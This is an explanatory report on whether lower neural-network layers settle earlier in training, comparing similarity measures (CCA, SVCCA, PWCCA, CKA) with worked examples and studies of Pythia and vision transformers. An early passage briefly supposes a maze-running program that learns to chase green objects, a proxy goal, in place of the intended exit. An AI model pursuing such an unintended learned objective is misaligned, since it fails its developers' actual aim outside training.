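# Bottom-up convergence and layer freezing in neural network training

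## Layers, representations and how their change is measured

In bottom-up convergence, the layers of a neural network nearest the input tend to approach their final form earlier in training than the layers nearest the output. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) reported this pattern for two image classifiers in *SVCCA*. In the same paper, they proposed saving computation by stopping updates to the lower layers partway through training, a practice called layer freezing.

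The pattern also bears on AI safety. A trained system's behaviour does not always serve the aim its developers trained it on, and if the lower layers take their final form early, they might restrict which aims the higher layers can later encode. Whether the lower layers do settle early depends on the definition of "final form" and on the measure used. For the same pair of representations, one common measure can return 0.5 and another 0.99.

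### The parts of a network and of a training run

A neural network is a chain of functions. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the field, write it as

$$f = f^{(L)} \circ f^{(L-1)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}.$$

The input goes into $f^{(1)}$, the result goes into $f^{(2)}$, and so on until $f^{(L)}$ produces the output. Each function is a layer, made up of neurons that each compute one number. In the simplest kind of layer, a neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Lower layers are nearer the input and higher layers are nearer the output; "early" and "late" refer only to time in training. Many networks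 also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that information can pass the layer unchanged.

Training adjusts the weights to improve a score, the training objective: a loss to bring down, such as the error in predicting the next word, or a reward to bring up. At each step the training program runs some examples through the network and computes the loss. It then works back from the output through the layers to find out how a small change in each weight would alter that loss. This is the backward pass, and its result is the gradient. A gradient update moves every weight $w$ a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}$:

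$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A run consists of a great many such updates. Now and then the program saves a copy of all the weights, a checkpoint, and most of what anyone knows about the order of events in training comes from comparing checkpoints afterwards. To freeze a layer is to leave its weights out of the updates while the rest of the network goes on training. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished network on new data or a new task.

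A learned objective is the outcome that a trained system's behaviour is in effect directed at, and it may differ from the training objective. Suppose developers reward a maze-running program for reaching the exit, and the exit in every training maze happens to be green. A program that heads for green things earns full reward throughout training, and its loss curve looks the same as that of a program that heads for exits. But it goes wrong in a maze that contains another green object, such as a potted plant. Greenness here is a proxy, a feature that accompanies the intended one in training but may not elsewhere.

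Most of the evidence on settling concerns representations. A layer's representation is the table of its activations on a fixed set of inputs. Each row holds the layer's encoding of one input, and each column holds one neuron's responses to all the inputs. Raghu and colleagues built their method on the columns. With $m$ inputs, they treat each neuron as a vector of $m$ numbers and the layer as the subspace those vectors span, which is the set of all their weighted sums.

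### What "settled" can mean

The simplest definition of a converged layer is one whose weights have stopped changing from one checkpoint to the next. This is easy to check but not very informative, because weights stop changing when the gradient vanishes, but also when engineers lower the learning rate towards zero, as they commonly do at the end of a run. A layer whose weights have stopped changing also still produces changing activations as long as the weights of any layer below it are changing.

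On another reading, a layer has converged when its representation has stopped changing, apart from a linear transformation. Linear transformations are exempt because the next layer begins by multiplying its input by its own weights, which can compensate for them. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows this for a layer $\sigma(XW + \beta)$, where $X$ is the activations from below. Replacing $X$ with $XA$, for any invertible matrix $A$, and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$ leaves the output unchanged. Neurons can therefore swap places or mix with one another without affecting the rest of the network, as long as the next layer's weights change to match. For this reason, Raghu and colleagues wanted a measure that disregards all such transformations. Kornblith and colleagues thought this disregarded too much, because gradient descent responds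 to the scale of directions in the activations (in the linear case, it learns along the high-variance ones first). They would disregard only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling.

Convergence can also mean that a layer's output is sufficient for the layers above it, regardless of how closely the layer matches its final checkpoint. A layer may be sufficient long before its representation stops changing. It may also stabilize in a form that works for the training task but lacks something a different task would need. Klabunde and colleagues make a corresponding distinction between representational similarity, which compares activations inside networks, and functional similarity, which compares outputs. If two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. However, two networks can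 produce similar outputs from quite different representations.

In this report, "settled" on its own means that a representation has stopped moving towards its final state, according to a stated measure and threshold. When researchers compare each checkpoint with the final one, every layer ends with a perfect score because the final checkpoint is compared with itself. Only the time at which a layer reaches the threshold is informative, and that time depends on the threshold chosen.

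### Four measures of similarity

Let the $n \times p_1$ matrix $X$ be a layer's representation at one checkpoint and the $n \times p_2$ matrix $Y$ its representation at another, over the same $n$ inputs, with the mean of each column subtracted.

**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** looks for a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible:

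$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,v} \ \mathrm{corr}(Xw, \, Yv).$$

CCA then finds the next most correlated pair among sums uncorrelated with those already found, and repeats this until the smaller layer has no directions left. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) derive all the correlation coefficients $\rho_i$ at once, as the singular values of $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}$, where the $\Sigma$s are the covariance matrices within and between the two layers. Each coefficient lies between 0 and 1. Mean CCA is their average, $\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \rho_i$, where $c$ is the smaller of $p_1$ and $p_2$.

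**SVCCA** (singular vector CCA) first reduces each layer's activations to the highest-variance directions that together explain 99% of the variance. It then applies CCA to those directions and averages the correlations. Raghu and colleagues took the low-variance directions to be mostly noise, and had some evidence that a network needs few directions. In a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, projecting the activations onto the 25 leading SVCCA directions barely changed accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

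**PWCCA** (projection-weighted CCA) keeps every direction and gives each a weight. Morcos and colleagues objected that a plain average treats all correlations as equally important. They scale each canonical direction of $X$ to a vector $h_i$ of length one, measure how much of the original neurons $x_j$ it accounts for, and weight its correlation accordingly:

$$\mathrm{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j \rangle|.$$

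PWCCA takes its weights from only one of the two layers, so swapping $X$ and $Y$ can change the score. In a test on artificial data with a known shared part and increasing unshared noise, the unweighted average increasingly underestimated the shared part, PWCCA stayed roughly constant, and SVCCA fell between the two.

**Linear CKA** (centered kernel alignment), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, starts from pairs of inputs. The matrix $XX^{\mathsf T}$ records how alike the layer's activations are for every pair of inputs, $YY^{\mathsf T}$ does the same for the other checkpoint, and CKA is the cosine between these two tables of likeness:

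$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\mathsf T}X\|_F \; \|Y^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Written out by principal directions, with $u_X^i$ the $i$-th direction of $X$ and $\lambda_X^i$ proportional to its variance, the numerator becomes $\sum_{i,j} \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2$. The average of the squared CCA coefficients contains the same sum without the $\lambda$s. CKA is thus close to a CCA in which every pair of directions counts in proportion to its variance.

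Kornblith and colleagues recommended CKA based on a sanity check. They trained ten convolutional networks (image networks that apply the same small filters across the picture) of identical design from different random starts, then used each measure to match layers in one network to the corresponding layers in another. Linear CKA was right 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, 11.1% for PWCCA and 9.9% for SVCCA with averaged correlations. All the measures did passably on Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. CKA became the usual choice after this. However, a measure can be good at matching layers across networks without being sensitive enough to follow one layer through its own training.

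### A worked example

Take four inputs and three patterns of response to them:

- $u_1 = (1, 1, -1, -1)$
- $u_2 = (1, -1, 1, -1)$
- $u_3 = (1, -1, -1, 1)$

Each pattern divides the four inputs into two pairs in a different way. Each sums to zero, so there is no mean to subtract. All have squared length 4, and any two have inner product zero, so they are uncorrelated. Suppose a layer of two neurons has activations $(3u_1, u_2)$ at an early checkpoint and $(3u_1, u_3)$ at the end of training. The neuron with the larger activations has not changed, while the other now divides the inputs in a way that is uncorrelated with its earlier division.

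CCA first matches $u_1$ with itself, at correlation 1. This leaves $u_2$ in one representation and $u_3$ in the other, which have correlation 0. Mean CCA is therefore $(1+0)/2 = 0.5$.

*SVCCA.* The squared lengths are 36 for the large neuron and 4 for the small one, or 90% and 10% of the total. SVCCA needs both directions to explain 99% of the variance, so it discards neither and again gives 0.5.

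The unit-length directions are $u_1/2$ and $u_2/2$. The first accounts for $\langle u_1/2,\, 3u_1\rangle = 6$ of the original activations and the second for $\langle u_2/2,\, u_2\rangle = 2$. PWCCA weights the directions' correlations, 1 and 0, by these amounts, so the score is $(6 \times 1 + 2 \times 0)/8 = 0.75$.

*Linear CKA.* The matrix $Y^{\mathsf T}X$ has one entry of 36 and three zeros, so the numerator is $36^2 = 1296$. Both $X^{\mathsf T}X$ and $Y^{\mathsf T}Y$ have 36 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each has norm $\sqrt{1296 + 16} = \sqrt{1312}$. The score is $1296/1312 \approx 0.988$.

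With a threshold of 0.95, for example, this layer would count as settled under CKA even though half of its features had yet to be replaced. The small neuron holds 10% of the variance, but CKA uses squared variances, so the neuron's share is only 16 parts in 1312, a little over 1%.

Whether the difference matters to the rest of the network depends on what is built on top of the early layer. Suppose the task is to tell inputs 1 and 4 from inputs 2 and 3, which is the pattern $u_3$. A linear readout from the early layer cannot do this, because $u_3$ correlates with neither neuron. Higher layers with a nonlinearity can, since $u_3$ is the entrywise product of $u_1$ and $u_2$. None of the four scores shows whether the early layer is sufficient for a linear readout or only for a deeper stack.

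Two small changes to the example show how much the scores owe to scale.

| Early layer → final layer | Mean CCA | SVCCA | PWCCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3u_1, u_2)$ → $(3u_1, u_3)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.988 |
| $(10u_1, u_2)$ → $(10u_1, u_3)$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.9999 |
| $3u_1$ and nine copies of $u_2$ → $3u_1$ and nine copies of $u_3$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the middle row, the large neuron holds just over 99% of the variance, so SVCCA discards the only direction that changed and gives a perfect match. In the bottom row, the layer has nine copies of the small neuron. The copies add no information, but CKA drops from 0.988 to 0.5. The CCA average in that row is taken over the two directions that the ten neurons span. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes this weakness more generally, as raw linear CKA is sensitive to duplicated neurons, unequal scaling and redundant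 added features.

Mean CCA stays at 0.5 throughout, but this apparent stability is partly due to the small size of the example. Centred responses to four inputs lie in a three-dimensional space, where any two planes through the origin share a line. Any two layers with two independent neurons each would therefore have one perfect correlation and a mean CCA of at least 0.5 on these inputs. With three independent neurons each, they would score 1 regardless of what they computed. Kornblith and colleagues proved more generally that a measure invariant to all invertible linear transformations cannot distinguish between full-rank representations at least as wide as the number of inputs. Convolutional layers are often that wide.

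### Low-variance features in real data

The problem in the toy layer also matters in practice, because high-variance directions do not always carry everything of interest. According to Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) demonstrated the problem on trained networks. Removing low-variance components from a representation can leave CKA almost unchanged even when it significantly lowers the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from the activations.

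In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random noise of the same shape as recordings of brain activity in monkeys, and gradually adjusted it to make it more similar to the recordings. As the similarity score rose, they checked whether a decoder could read the variables of the monkeys' task from this artificial data. For one dataset, in which the monkeys had to attend to either colour or motion, the decoder did worse on the artificial data than on the real recordings even when CKA was close to its maximum. The optimisation captured the largest component of the recordings first. The next component appeared only at a much higher score under CKA than under angular Procrustes, which rotates one representation onto the other and measures the remaining difference.

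In the same experiments, the score at which the task variables became readable depended on the measure and the dataset, so no single score counts as good everywhere. This complicates studies of the order in which layers train. Layers differ in how their variance spreads over directions, so a single threshold may be reached in one layer when nearly all components are in place, and in another when only the two or three largest are.

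### What goes on moving after performance has converged

Averages also hide how unevenly a layer changes. Morcos and colleagues used individual CCA coefficients to compare layers during training with their final state, in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and in recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time, trained on two text collections. Many coefficients were still changing well after the network's performance had reached its final level.

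Morcos and colleagues then tested whether the directions that stabilise early remain stable. They compared a layer early in training with the same layer at the halfway point, and selected the 100 best-matched directions and the 100 worst-matched. Over the rest of training, the best-matched directions remained stable, while the worst-matched ones quickly lost their correlation with the layer. The researchers called the stable directions signal and the unstable ones noise. In their interpretation, the network has what its task requires by halfway through training, and the noise approaches its final value only towards the end.

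It is fair to infer from the timing that the network did not need the unstable directions to keep performing well. Calling these directions "noise" goes slightly further, because the experiment concerned only performance on the training task. A direction that contributes nothing to that task might still carry a distinction that another objective would use, as $u_3$ does in the example if the first task needs only $u_1$. Mean CCA can also make a layer look unsettled long after everything its task depends on is in place. PWCCA corrects this, as intended, by giving small directions less weight, but it therefore registers less of what happens in them.

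### Chance levels and untrained networks

A score of 0.8 means little unless one knows what unrelated representations would get. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that for CKA the answer is often well above zero. For two independent representations of width $d$ over $n$ inputs, the expected score grows roughly as $d/n$. CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA suffer from the same kind of inflation. The remedy is to shuffle the rows of one representation, so that its entry for one input lines up with the other's entry for a different input, recompute the score, and repeat this a few hundred times. If $\tau$ is the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

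$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\; 0\right),$$

with $s_{\max}$ the highest value the measure can take. The correction can be large. Across 204 pairings of vision and language models, the correlation between linear CKA and the ability of the language model fell from 0.86 to 0.45 with calibration. A measure that counts how many nearest neighbours an input has in common in the two representations held at about 0.85.

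The four-input layer fails this test. There are 24 ways to pair its early rows with its final rows. CKA averages about 0.41 across these pairings, and 8 of them score 0.988 or more. Real studies use thousands of inputs, so they don't have this problem, but layer width is still a concern because it varies within a network. The lower layers of convolutional networks have very many neurons if each image position is counted separately, and wider layers get higher similarity scores by chance, whatever they are compared with. That alone could make lower layers seem to settle sooner. When Raghu and colleagues compared a layer with itself, they avoided this by treating each image position as an additional data point, so that only the channels (the distinct filters) counted as neurons.

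Noise in the activations can also distort CKA scores. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding random noise to language-model representations, or shuffling which item matched which, raised the standard CKA score, while a debiased version stayed near its noise-free level. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives an effect in the opposite direction. When irrelevant noise swamps one of two otherwise identical representations, CKA falls to at most the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$, where $k$ is the number of signal dimensions and $P$ the number of inputs. The two results are compatible if heavy noise pulls both high and low scores towards a value that depends on the numbers of dimensions and inputs and hardly at all on what the networks compute. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) argues that corrections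 to CKA can reduce the bias from finite samples of inputs and neurons but never remove it entirely, and proposes a different distance that can be estimated without bias.

Both chance and the untrained network can serve as baselines for similarity scores. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and computed linear CKA for all 91 pairs. The trained models averaged 0.612, while the untrained models, with random weights, averaged 0.864. The proposed explanation is that the common architecture makes the models alike at the start and training then drives them apart.

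These numbers may be inflated, because models of this scale have layers more than a thousand neurons wide, and raw CKA tends to run high at that width with only 800 inputs. But the overlap of nearest neighbours was also higher for untrained pairs (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435), and chance would give less than 0.01, so width alone does not explain the results. The trained average also combines very different values. Usama and Chang report 0.875 in the layers before the point where a probe could first tell whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after it.

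Kornblith and colleagues had earlier found that trained image networks resemble one another far more than they resemble untrained ones. This is compatible with the 2026 figure, which compares untrained networks only with each other. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained image network with one that had only random weights and with one that had memorised random labels. CKA was fairly high in the lowest layers in both comparisons, although the filters looked drastically different and were not equally useful.

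In studies of training order, a curve of similarity to the final checkpoint should therefore include its value at step zero. If a lower layer starts at 0.8, the architecture and input statistics may account for most of its apparent early settling. None of the experiments above compared a network with its own starting point, so their figures do not apply directly to these curves.

### When the score and the function part company

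CKA is also sensitive to outliers. Davari and colleagues proved that moving some of the points in a copy of a representation far in one direction pushes CKA between the original and the copy towards a limit that is usually small. Moving a single point is enough if it goes far enough. In a synthetic test, they drew 10,000 points from each of two separate cubes in 1,000 dimensions and shifted one cube as a whole. CKA soon fell below 0.2, even though the arrangement of points within each cube was unchanged and the cubes stayed apart. They also shifted the activations of one class in a real network on CIFAR-10. CKA fell almost to zero, while the same linear classifier still classified over 90% of the images correctly.

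Davari and colleagues could also manipulate the CKA score deliberately. They started from an image classifier with 85.9% accuracy and retrained it to keep its outputs while making its first and last layers as similar as possible under CKA. The retrained model's accuracy was 85.4%. In other runs, they made the pattern of similarities between layers look like a Christmas tree. Ordinary training does not reward such manipulation, and the researchers say they do not aim to discredit CKA in general. They recommend using more than one measure and being cautious when nobody controls how the model was produced.

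Model stitching tests more directly whether a layer supplies enough for the layers above it. Researchers join the lower layers of one network to the higher layers of another through a small connecting layer, then measure how well the combined network does the task. To study training, they could join the lower layers of an early checkpoint to the higher layers of the final one. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports stitched networks that perform well even though CKA between the matched activations drops significantly. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adds that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, whereas the accuracy of a stitched network can be interpreted. However, a stitching result applies only to the task tested. If an early lower layer serves the final network well at classifying photographs, the test doesn't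 show whether it could serve another objective.

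## What tracked training runs show about which layers settle first

To find out when a layer settles, researchers compare it with its own state at the end of the run. If $R_\ell(t)$ is the representation of layer $\ell$ at time $t$, and $T$ is the end of training, they plot

$$s_\ell(t) = \mathrm{sim}\big(R_\ell(t),\, R_\ell(T)\big),$$

with one of the similarity measures in place of "sim".

Researchers have found that lower layers settle first in convolutional networks, recurrent networks, and language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Vision transformers are the main exception. How much earlier the lower layers settle depends a good deal on the measure used and on the learning rate schedule.

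### Image classifiers and recurrent networks

Raghu and colleagues tracked two networks trained on CIFAR-10. One was a small convolutional network with four convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and an output layer. The other was a residual network with three groups of ten blocks. At each point in training, they compared every layer with every layer of the finished network, which gave a grid of SVCCA scores. The diagonal of the grid holds $s_\ell(t)$, the similarity between a layer and its own final state. The other entries show whether a partly trained layer resembles a different layer of the final network.

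High scores appeared on the diagonal first for the lower layers, then for the higher ones. Some other patterns in the grids come from the networks' design. Batch normalisation layers, which rescale the activations of the layer below, stayed almost perfectly similar to that layer throughout training because CCA disregards scale. In the residual network, residual connections carried the content of lower layers upwards, producing stripes of high similarity between distant layers. Neighbouring layers of such a network therefore do not provide independent evidence of the order in which layers settle.

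In the study that introduced the pattern, Raghu and colleagues wrote that networks "broadly" converge from the bottom up, except for the very top layers. The output layer is unusual in these networks. It has only ten neurons on CIFAR-10, and the labels fix what those neurons should produce from the first training step.

They also tracked a stacked LSTM, a recurrent network whose memory cells carry information along a text. They trained it to predict words in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text. Its lower layers again converged faster than its upper ones.

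Morcos and colleagues extended this to LSTM language models trained on the Penn Treebank and on WikiText-2, a larger collection. Using PWCCA, they found that lower layers clearly settled before higher ones in shallow networks on both collections, and they found a similar order in a deeper network on WikiText-2. When they replaced PWCCA's weighted average of the CCA coefficients with a plain mean, the result for the deeper network changed noticeably.

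They took this as a reason to prefer the weighted version. This risks circularity, since a measure that shows the expected pattern more clearly is not necessarily more accurate. However, they also ran a control that does not depend on CCA. Cosine and Euclidean distance, which compare activations neuron by neuron without realignment, both showed the lower layers converging first, though with much more noise. The alignment step therefore does not produce this order. The lower layers approach their actual final activations sooner, not just a rotated or mixed version of them.

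However, all three of these measures give more weight to large activations, and the results changed under the plain mean, which does not. The LSTM evidence is therefore good for the dominant directions in each layer and weaker for the rest. This fits the earlier finding that many CCA coefficients keep changing after performance levels off.

### What happens when the learning rate falls

In these studies' curves, layers seem to approach their final state smoothly, but this depends on the training schedule. In *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks*, Saini, Devineni and Papalexakis (2021) trained three families of image networks (ResNets, Wide ResNets and DenseNets) on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. Each run lasted 100 epochs (passes through the training data), with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and was multiplied by 0.2 after every 30 epochs.

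Their measure begins by asking which inputs a layer groups together. They write the activations for each input as a weighted sum of the activations for as few other inputs as possible. With the inputs as the columns of $X$ and the weights in a matrix $C$, they solve

$$\min_{C} \; \|C\|_1 + \frac{\tau}{2}\,\|X - XC\|_F^2 \qquad \text{with } c_{ii} = 0,$$

where the first term keeps most of the weights at zero and $\tau$ sets how closely the sums must match. The weights define a graph that links each input to the ones used to reconstruct it. Saini and colleagues then applied CKA to the graphs from two epochs, in place of the raw activations.

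Lower layers reached their final graphs sooner. But at every cut in the learning rate, the network's accuracy and the layers' similarity to their final state rose sharply. Similarity rose more in the higher layers.

At epoch 29, just before the first learning-rate cut, a higher layer's similarity to its final state may have been flat for several epochs, and someone watching the run could reasonably conclude that the layer had finished. One epoch later it moves again. A plateau shows only that the layer has gone as far as it will go at the current learning rate. And because the final state depends on the schedule, the same layer would have counted as settled at epoch 29 if the engineers had stopped the run at epoch 30.

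The schedule also limits how far any layer can move near the end. Adding up the learning rate over the epochs gives a rough budget for movement:

| Epochs | Learning rate | Share of the summed learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 0.1 | 80.5% |
| 31–60 | 0.02 | 16.1% |
| 61–90 | 0.004 | 3.2% |
| 91–100 | 0.0008 | 0.2% |

In the last ten epochs, almost any layer would look settled.

Saini and colleagues suggest that cutting the learning rate helps the network escape saddle points and poor local minima. Another possibility is that the updates may keep overshooting at a high learning rate, so that the weights bounce around within a region and only move towards its centre once the rate is cut. If so, the higher layers had already found the right region before the cut and were merely noisy. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. Averaging the weights over several epochs before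 a cut would help to distinguish them, since it would cancel much of the bouncing.

For the same runs, Saini and colleagues also computed the modularity of each graph, which measures how much more densely inputs of the same class are linked than chance would predict. Modularity levelled off sooner in lower layers, even though, unlike $s_\ell(t)$, it does not depend on the final checkpoint and so is not forced towards a particular value at the end. But this is less direct evidence that lower layers settle first, because they never separate the classes very far and so have less modularity to gain.

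They also computed ordinary linear CKA on the activations. It gave a much cleaner bottom-up order than the graphs did and showed every layer approaching its final state much faster. The networks and runs were identical, so the difference is entirely due to the measure. The high-variance directions that dominate linear CKA can settle while the finer arrangement of the inputs is still changing.

### Language models: the Pythia checkpoints

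Pythia is a family of language models whose developers published the checkpoints and training data. In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) studied five of these models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and 6 to 32 layers, all trained on the same text in the same order for 143,000 steps. They used linear CKA on the last batch of training text to compare each model's final checkpoint with earlier ones, starting at step 0 with closely spaced steps and then moving to every 10,000 steps.

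A layer in these models has two components. Attention lets each position in the text draw on other positions, and a small fully connected network, the MLP, then processes each position separately. Both add their result to a running sum, the residual stream. In the notation of the paper,

$$x' = x_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}(x_{\ell-1}), \qquad x_\ell = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x').$$

Diehl Martinez and colleagues compared the two added terms across checkpoints, not the running sum $x_\ell$. The choice makes a large difference. In the earlier toy example, the layer's activations go from $(3u_1, u_2)$ to $(3u_1, u_3)$. If the large neuron comes up unchanged from below through a residual connection and the layer itself adds the small one, CKA is 0.988 on the running sum but 0 on the layer's own contribution. Comparing running sums makes higher layers look more settled than they are, because each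 sum includes everything the lower layers have contributed.

In models of every size, lower layers approached their final state faster than higher layers. The models differed mainly in how many of the higher layers also did so early in training. By 20% of training, the average CKA score in the 2.8-billion-parameter model was about 0.8 for the MLPs and 0.7 for attention. In the two smallest models it was around 0.5, and most of their layers only reached their final state towards the end of training.

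Diehl Martinez and colleagues describe nearly all layers of the larger models as stabilising within the first 20% of training. That is a generous description of CKA scores of 0.7 and 0.8, because a layer can score 0.8 even if most of its variance is in directions that later change. For example, a layer might have one direction of variance 10 and 25 directions of variance 1, all uncorrelated. If the rest of training replaced the 25 small directions, which hold 71% of the variance, with new ones and left the large direction alone, CKA between the two states would be $100/125 = 0.8$. Replacing two of ten equally large directions would also give 0.8, so the score alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

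In a later analysis, they counted a layer as converging early if it reached a CKA of 0.45 within the first 10% of training. This works for sorting layers into faster and slower ones, but a layer that meets the threshold may still be changing.

Differences in learning rate complicate the comparison between model sizes. The smallest model trained with a peak learning rate of $10^{-3}$ and the largest with $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$, about six times lower. Larger Pythia models, like larger models in general, usually need lower rates, but some of the 2.8-billion-parameter model's stability may come from its smaller steps. This doesn't affect the order in which layers settle within one model, since all of its layers shared the same schedule.

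Diehl Martinez and colleagues also looked for properties that accompany fast convergence. They computed the effective rank of the matrices that write into the residual stream, which is roughly the number of directions a matrix uses. If $p_k$ is the $k$-th singular value divided by the sum of all singular values, the effective rank is $\exp(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k)$. It equals the full number of dimensions when all singular values are equal, and 1 when only one is nonzero. They divided it by the number of available dimensions to compare models of different widths.

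Attention layers that converged early tended to have a high effective rank. The correlation fell from 1.0 in the smallest model to 0.73 in the largest, and for MLPs it fell from 0.63 to 0.11. The perfect correlation is based on six layers, each given a yes or no for early convergence and for high rank. In the smaller models, effective rank also tended to fall in the higher layers as training went on, so a correlation across layers can't separate the effect of rank from that of depth. The researchers call the relationship purely correlational and note that they tested one family of models on one dataset, and that 2.8 billion parameters is small compared with models that have hundreds of billions.

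By a different measure, layers in the same family of models settle much later. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) builds a dictionary from each layer's activations at successive checkpoints and compares it with the dictionary from the last checkpoint. In the Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, only the dictionaries of the lowest two layers became stable, and they did so during the last third of training. Just before the end of training, each layer's dictionary was less similar to its final version than the dictionary of the layer below was to its own.

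So the order held again, but "settled" came to mean something far more demanding. In the 410-million-parameter model, two layers out of 24 qualified.

Pythia's learning rate helps in interpreting both results. It rises briefly and then falls along a cosine curve. Apart from that rise, the first 20% of steps account for 35–39% of the summed learning rate and the last third for only 6–11%, depending on whether the rate ends at a tenth of its peak or at zero. A large model that reaches a CKA of 0.8 after 20% of training therefore still has most of its summed learning rate ahead of it, yet it stays similar, at least in its dominant directions. In the ITDA experiments, the stability of the two lowest layers is less notable than the continued change in the others, because the learning rate was by then too low for any layer to move very far.

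### Fine-tuning a language model

Researchers usually have only the network's states before and after fine-tuning, which show how much each layer changed but not which one settled first.

Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, trained models of the Pythia design, with up to a billion parameters, on general web text. Some also went through midtraining, an intermediate phase that mixes specialised data into the general text; here, program code made up 20% of the mixture. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on Python code and used linear CKA to compare the layers before and after.

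During fine-tuning, the final layer changed less in models that had gone through midtraining than in those that had not, at every model size tested. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of model were very similar. Liu and colleagues conclude that midtraining had already made some of the needed changes, leaving less for fine-tuning to change near the output. The effect was clearer when they probed the models with code than with ordinary web text.

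Fine-tuning provides information about the higher layers that the pretraining curves do not. How much the final layer has to change in fine-tuning depends on how far the new data is from what the model has already seen, so a small change reflects both the layer and the data. A high CKA in the lower layers would not show that they had finished training.

### Vision transformers, where layers change together

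The strongest evidence against a general bottom-up order comes from Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*. They say earlier work had looked at relatively few moments in training. For example, the paper on AutoFreeze, a method for freezing layers during fine-tuning, followed the language model BERT for four epochs. Sharon and Dar used CKA to compare each layer with itself at every pair of epochs on a dense grid, which has the advantage of giving the final checkpoint no special role.

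The experiments used a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Training ran for 4,000 epochs, usually at a constant learning rate of 0.0001. The constant-rate runs could not produce the jumps that Saini and colleagues saw each time the learning rate was cut. Over such a long run, a network passes through three phases. It first learns general features, then memorises unusual or mislabelled examples, and finally keeps training after it already fits nearly all of its training data.

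In the vision transformer, the layers moved from one phase to the next abruptly and at the same time. This happened on CIFAR-10, both with correct labels and with 20% of the labels wrong, and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. In the ResNet, the layers changed more gradually and at different times. Only some layers, such as the first convolution and the fourth block, changed in step with the phases.

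If all layers change at the same time, none of them settles first. But this does not necessarily fully refute bottom-up convergence, even for vision transformers, because Sharon and Dar compared the outputs of whole blocks, which are running sums. When a lower block changes what it adds, the output of every block above it changes too. Sharon and Dar attribute the synchrony to the strong effect of residual connections in this architecture. Their measurements don't show whether the contributions of individual blocks, which Diehl Martinez and colleagues measured in Pythia, would also change at the same time.

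The layers may also be less synchronized at the bottom of the network. Sharon and Dar list blocks 4 to 12 as examples of layers aligned with the phases, which leaves out the lowest three. They placed the boundary between the first two phases by hand after looking at the similarity maps. A short lag between layers would be hard to detect this way on a scale of thousands of epochs.

Pythia models are also transformers, and their lower layers converged first, so the architecture alone cannot explain the difference. The two studies also differ in the kind of data, the part of the layer they measured, and the length of training. Pythia training made about one and a half passes through the text.

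A second study of vision transformers leaves open which layers settle first. Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-II*, trained a smaller model, ViT-Small/16, for 100 epochs on a hundred classes of photographs. They found that the layers became less like each other during training, quickly at first and then more slowly. At epochs 1, 20, 50 and 100, they also measured how the representations of different image patches vary together, which changed modestly in the lowest layer and most in the last block. The amount a layer changes doesn't establish when it settles, because a layer that changes little may still finish late, and one that changes a lot may do so all at once near the beginning.

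### When the lowest layer moves late

The ResNet in Sharon and Dar's experiments produced a second exception, in the first layer, which should have been the most settled. They trained the network with Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Once the network fitted its training data almost perfectly, the first layer's representation became more similar to a random, untrained one than to its own state at the epochs with the best test accuracy. It also resembled the first layers of untrained networks with different random weights, so it was not just returning to its own starting point.

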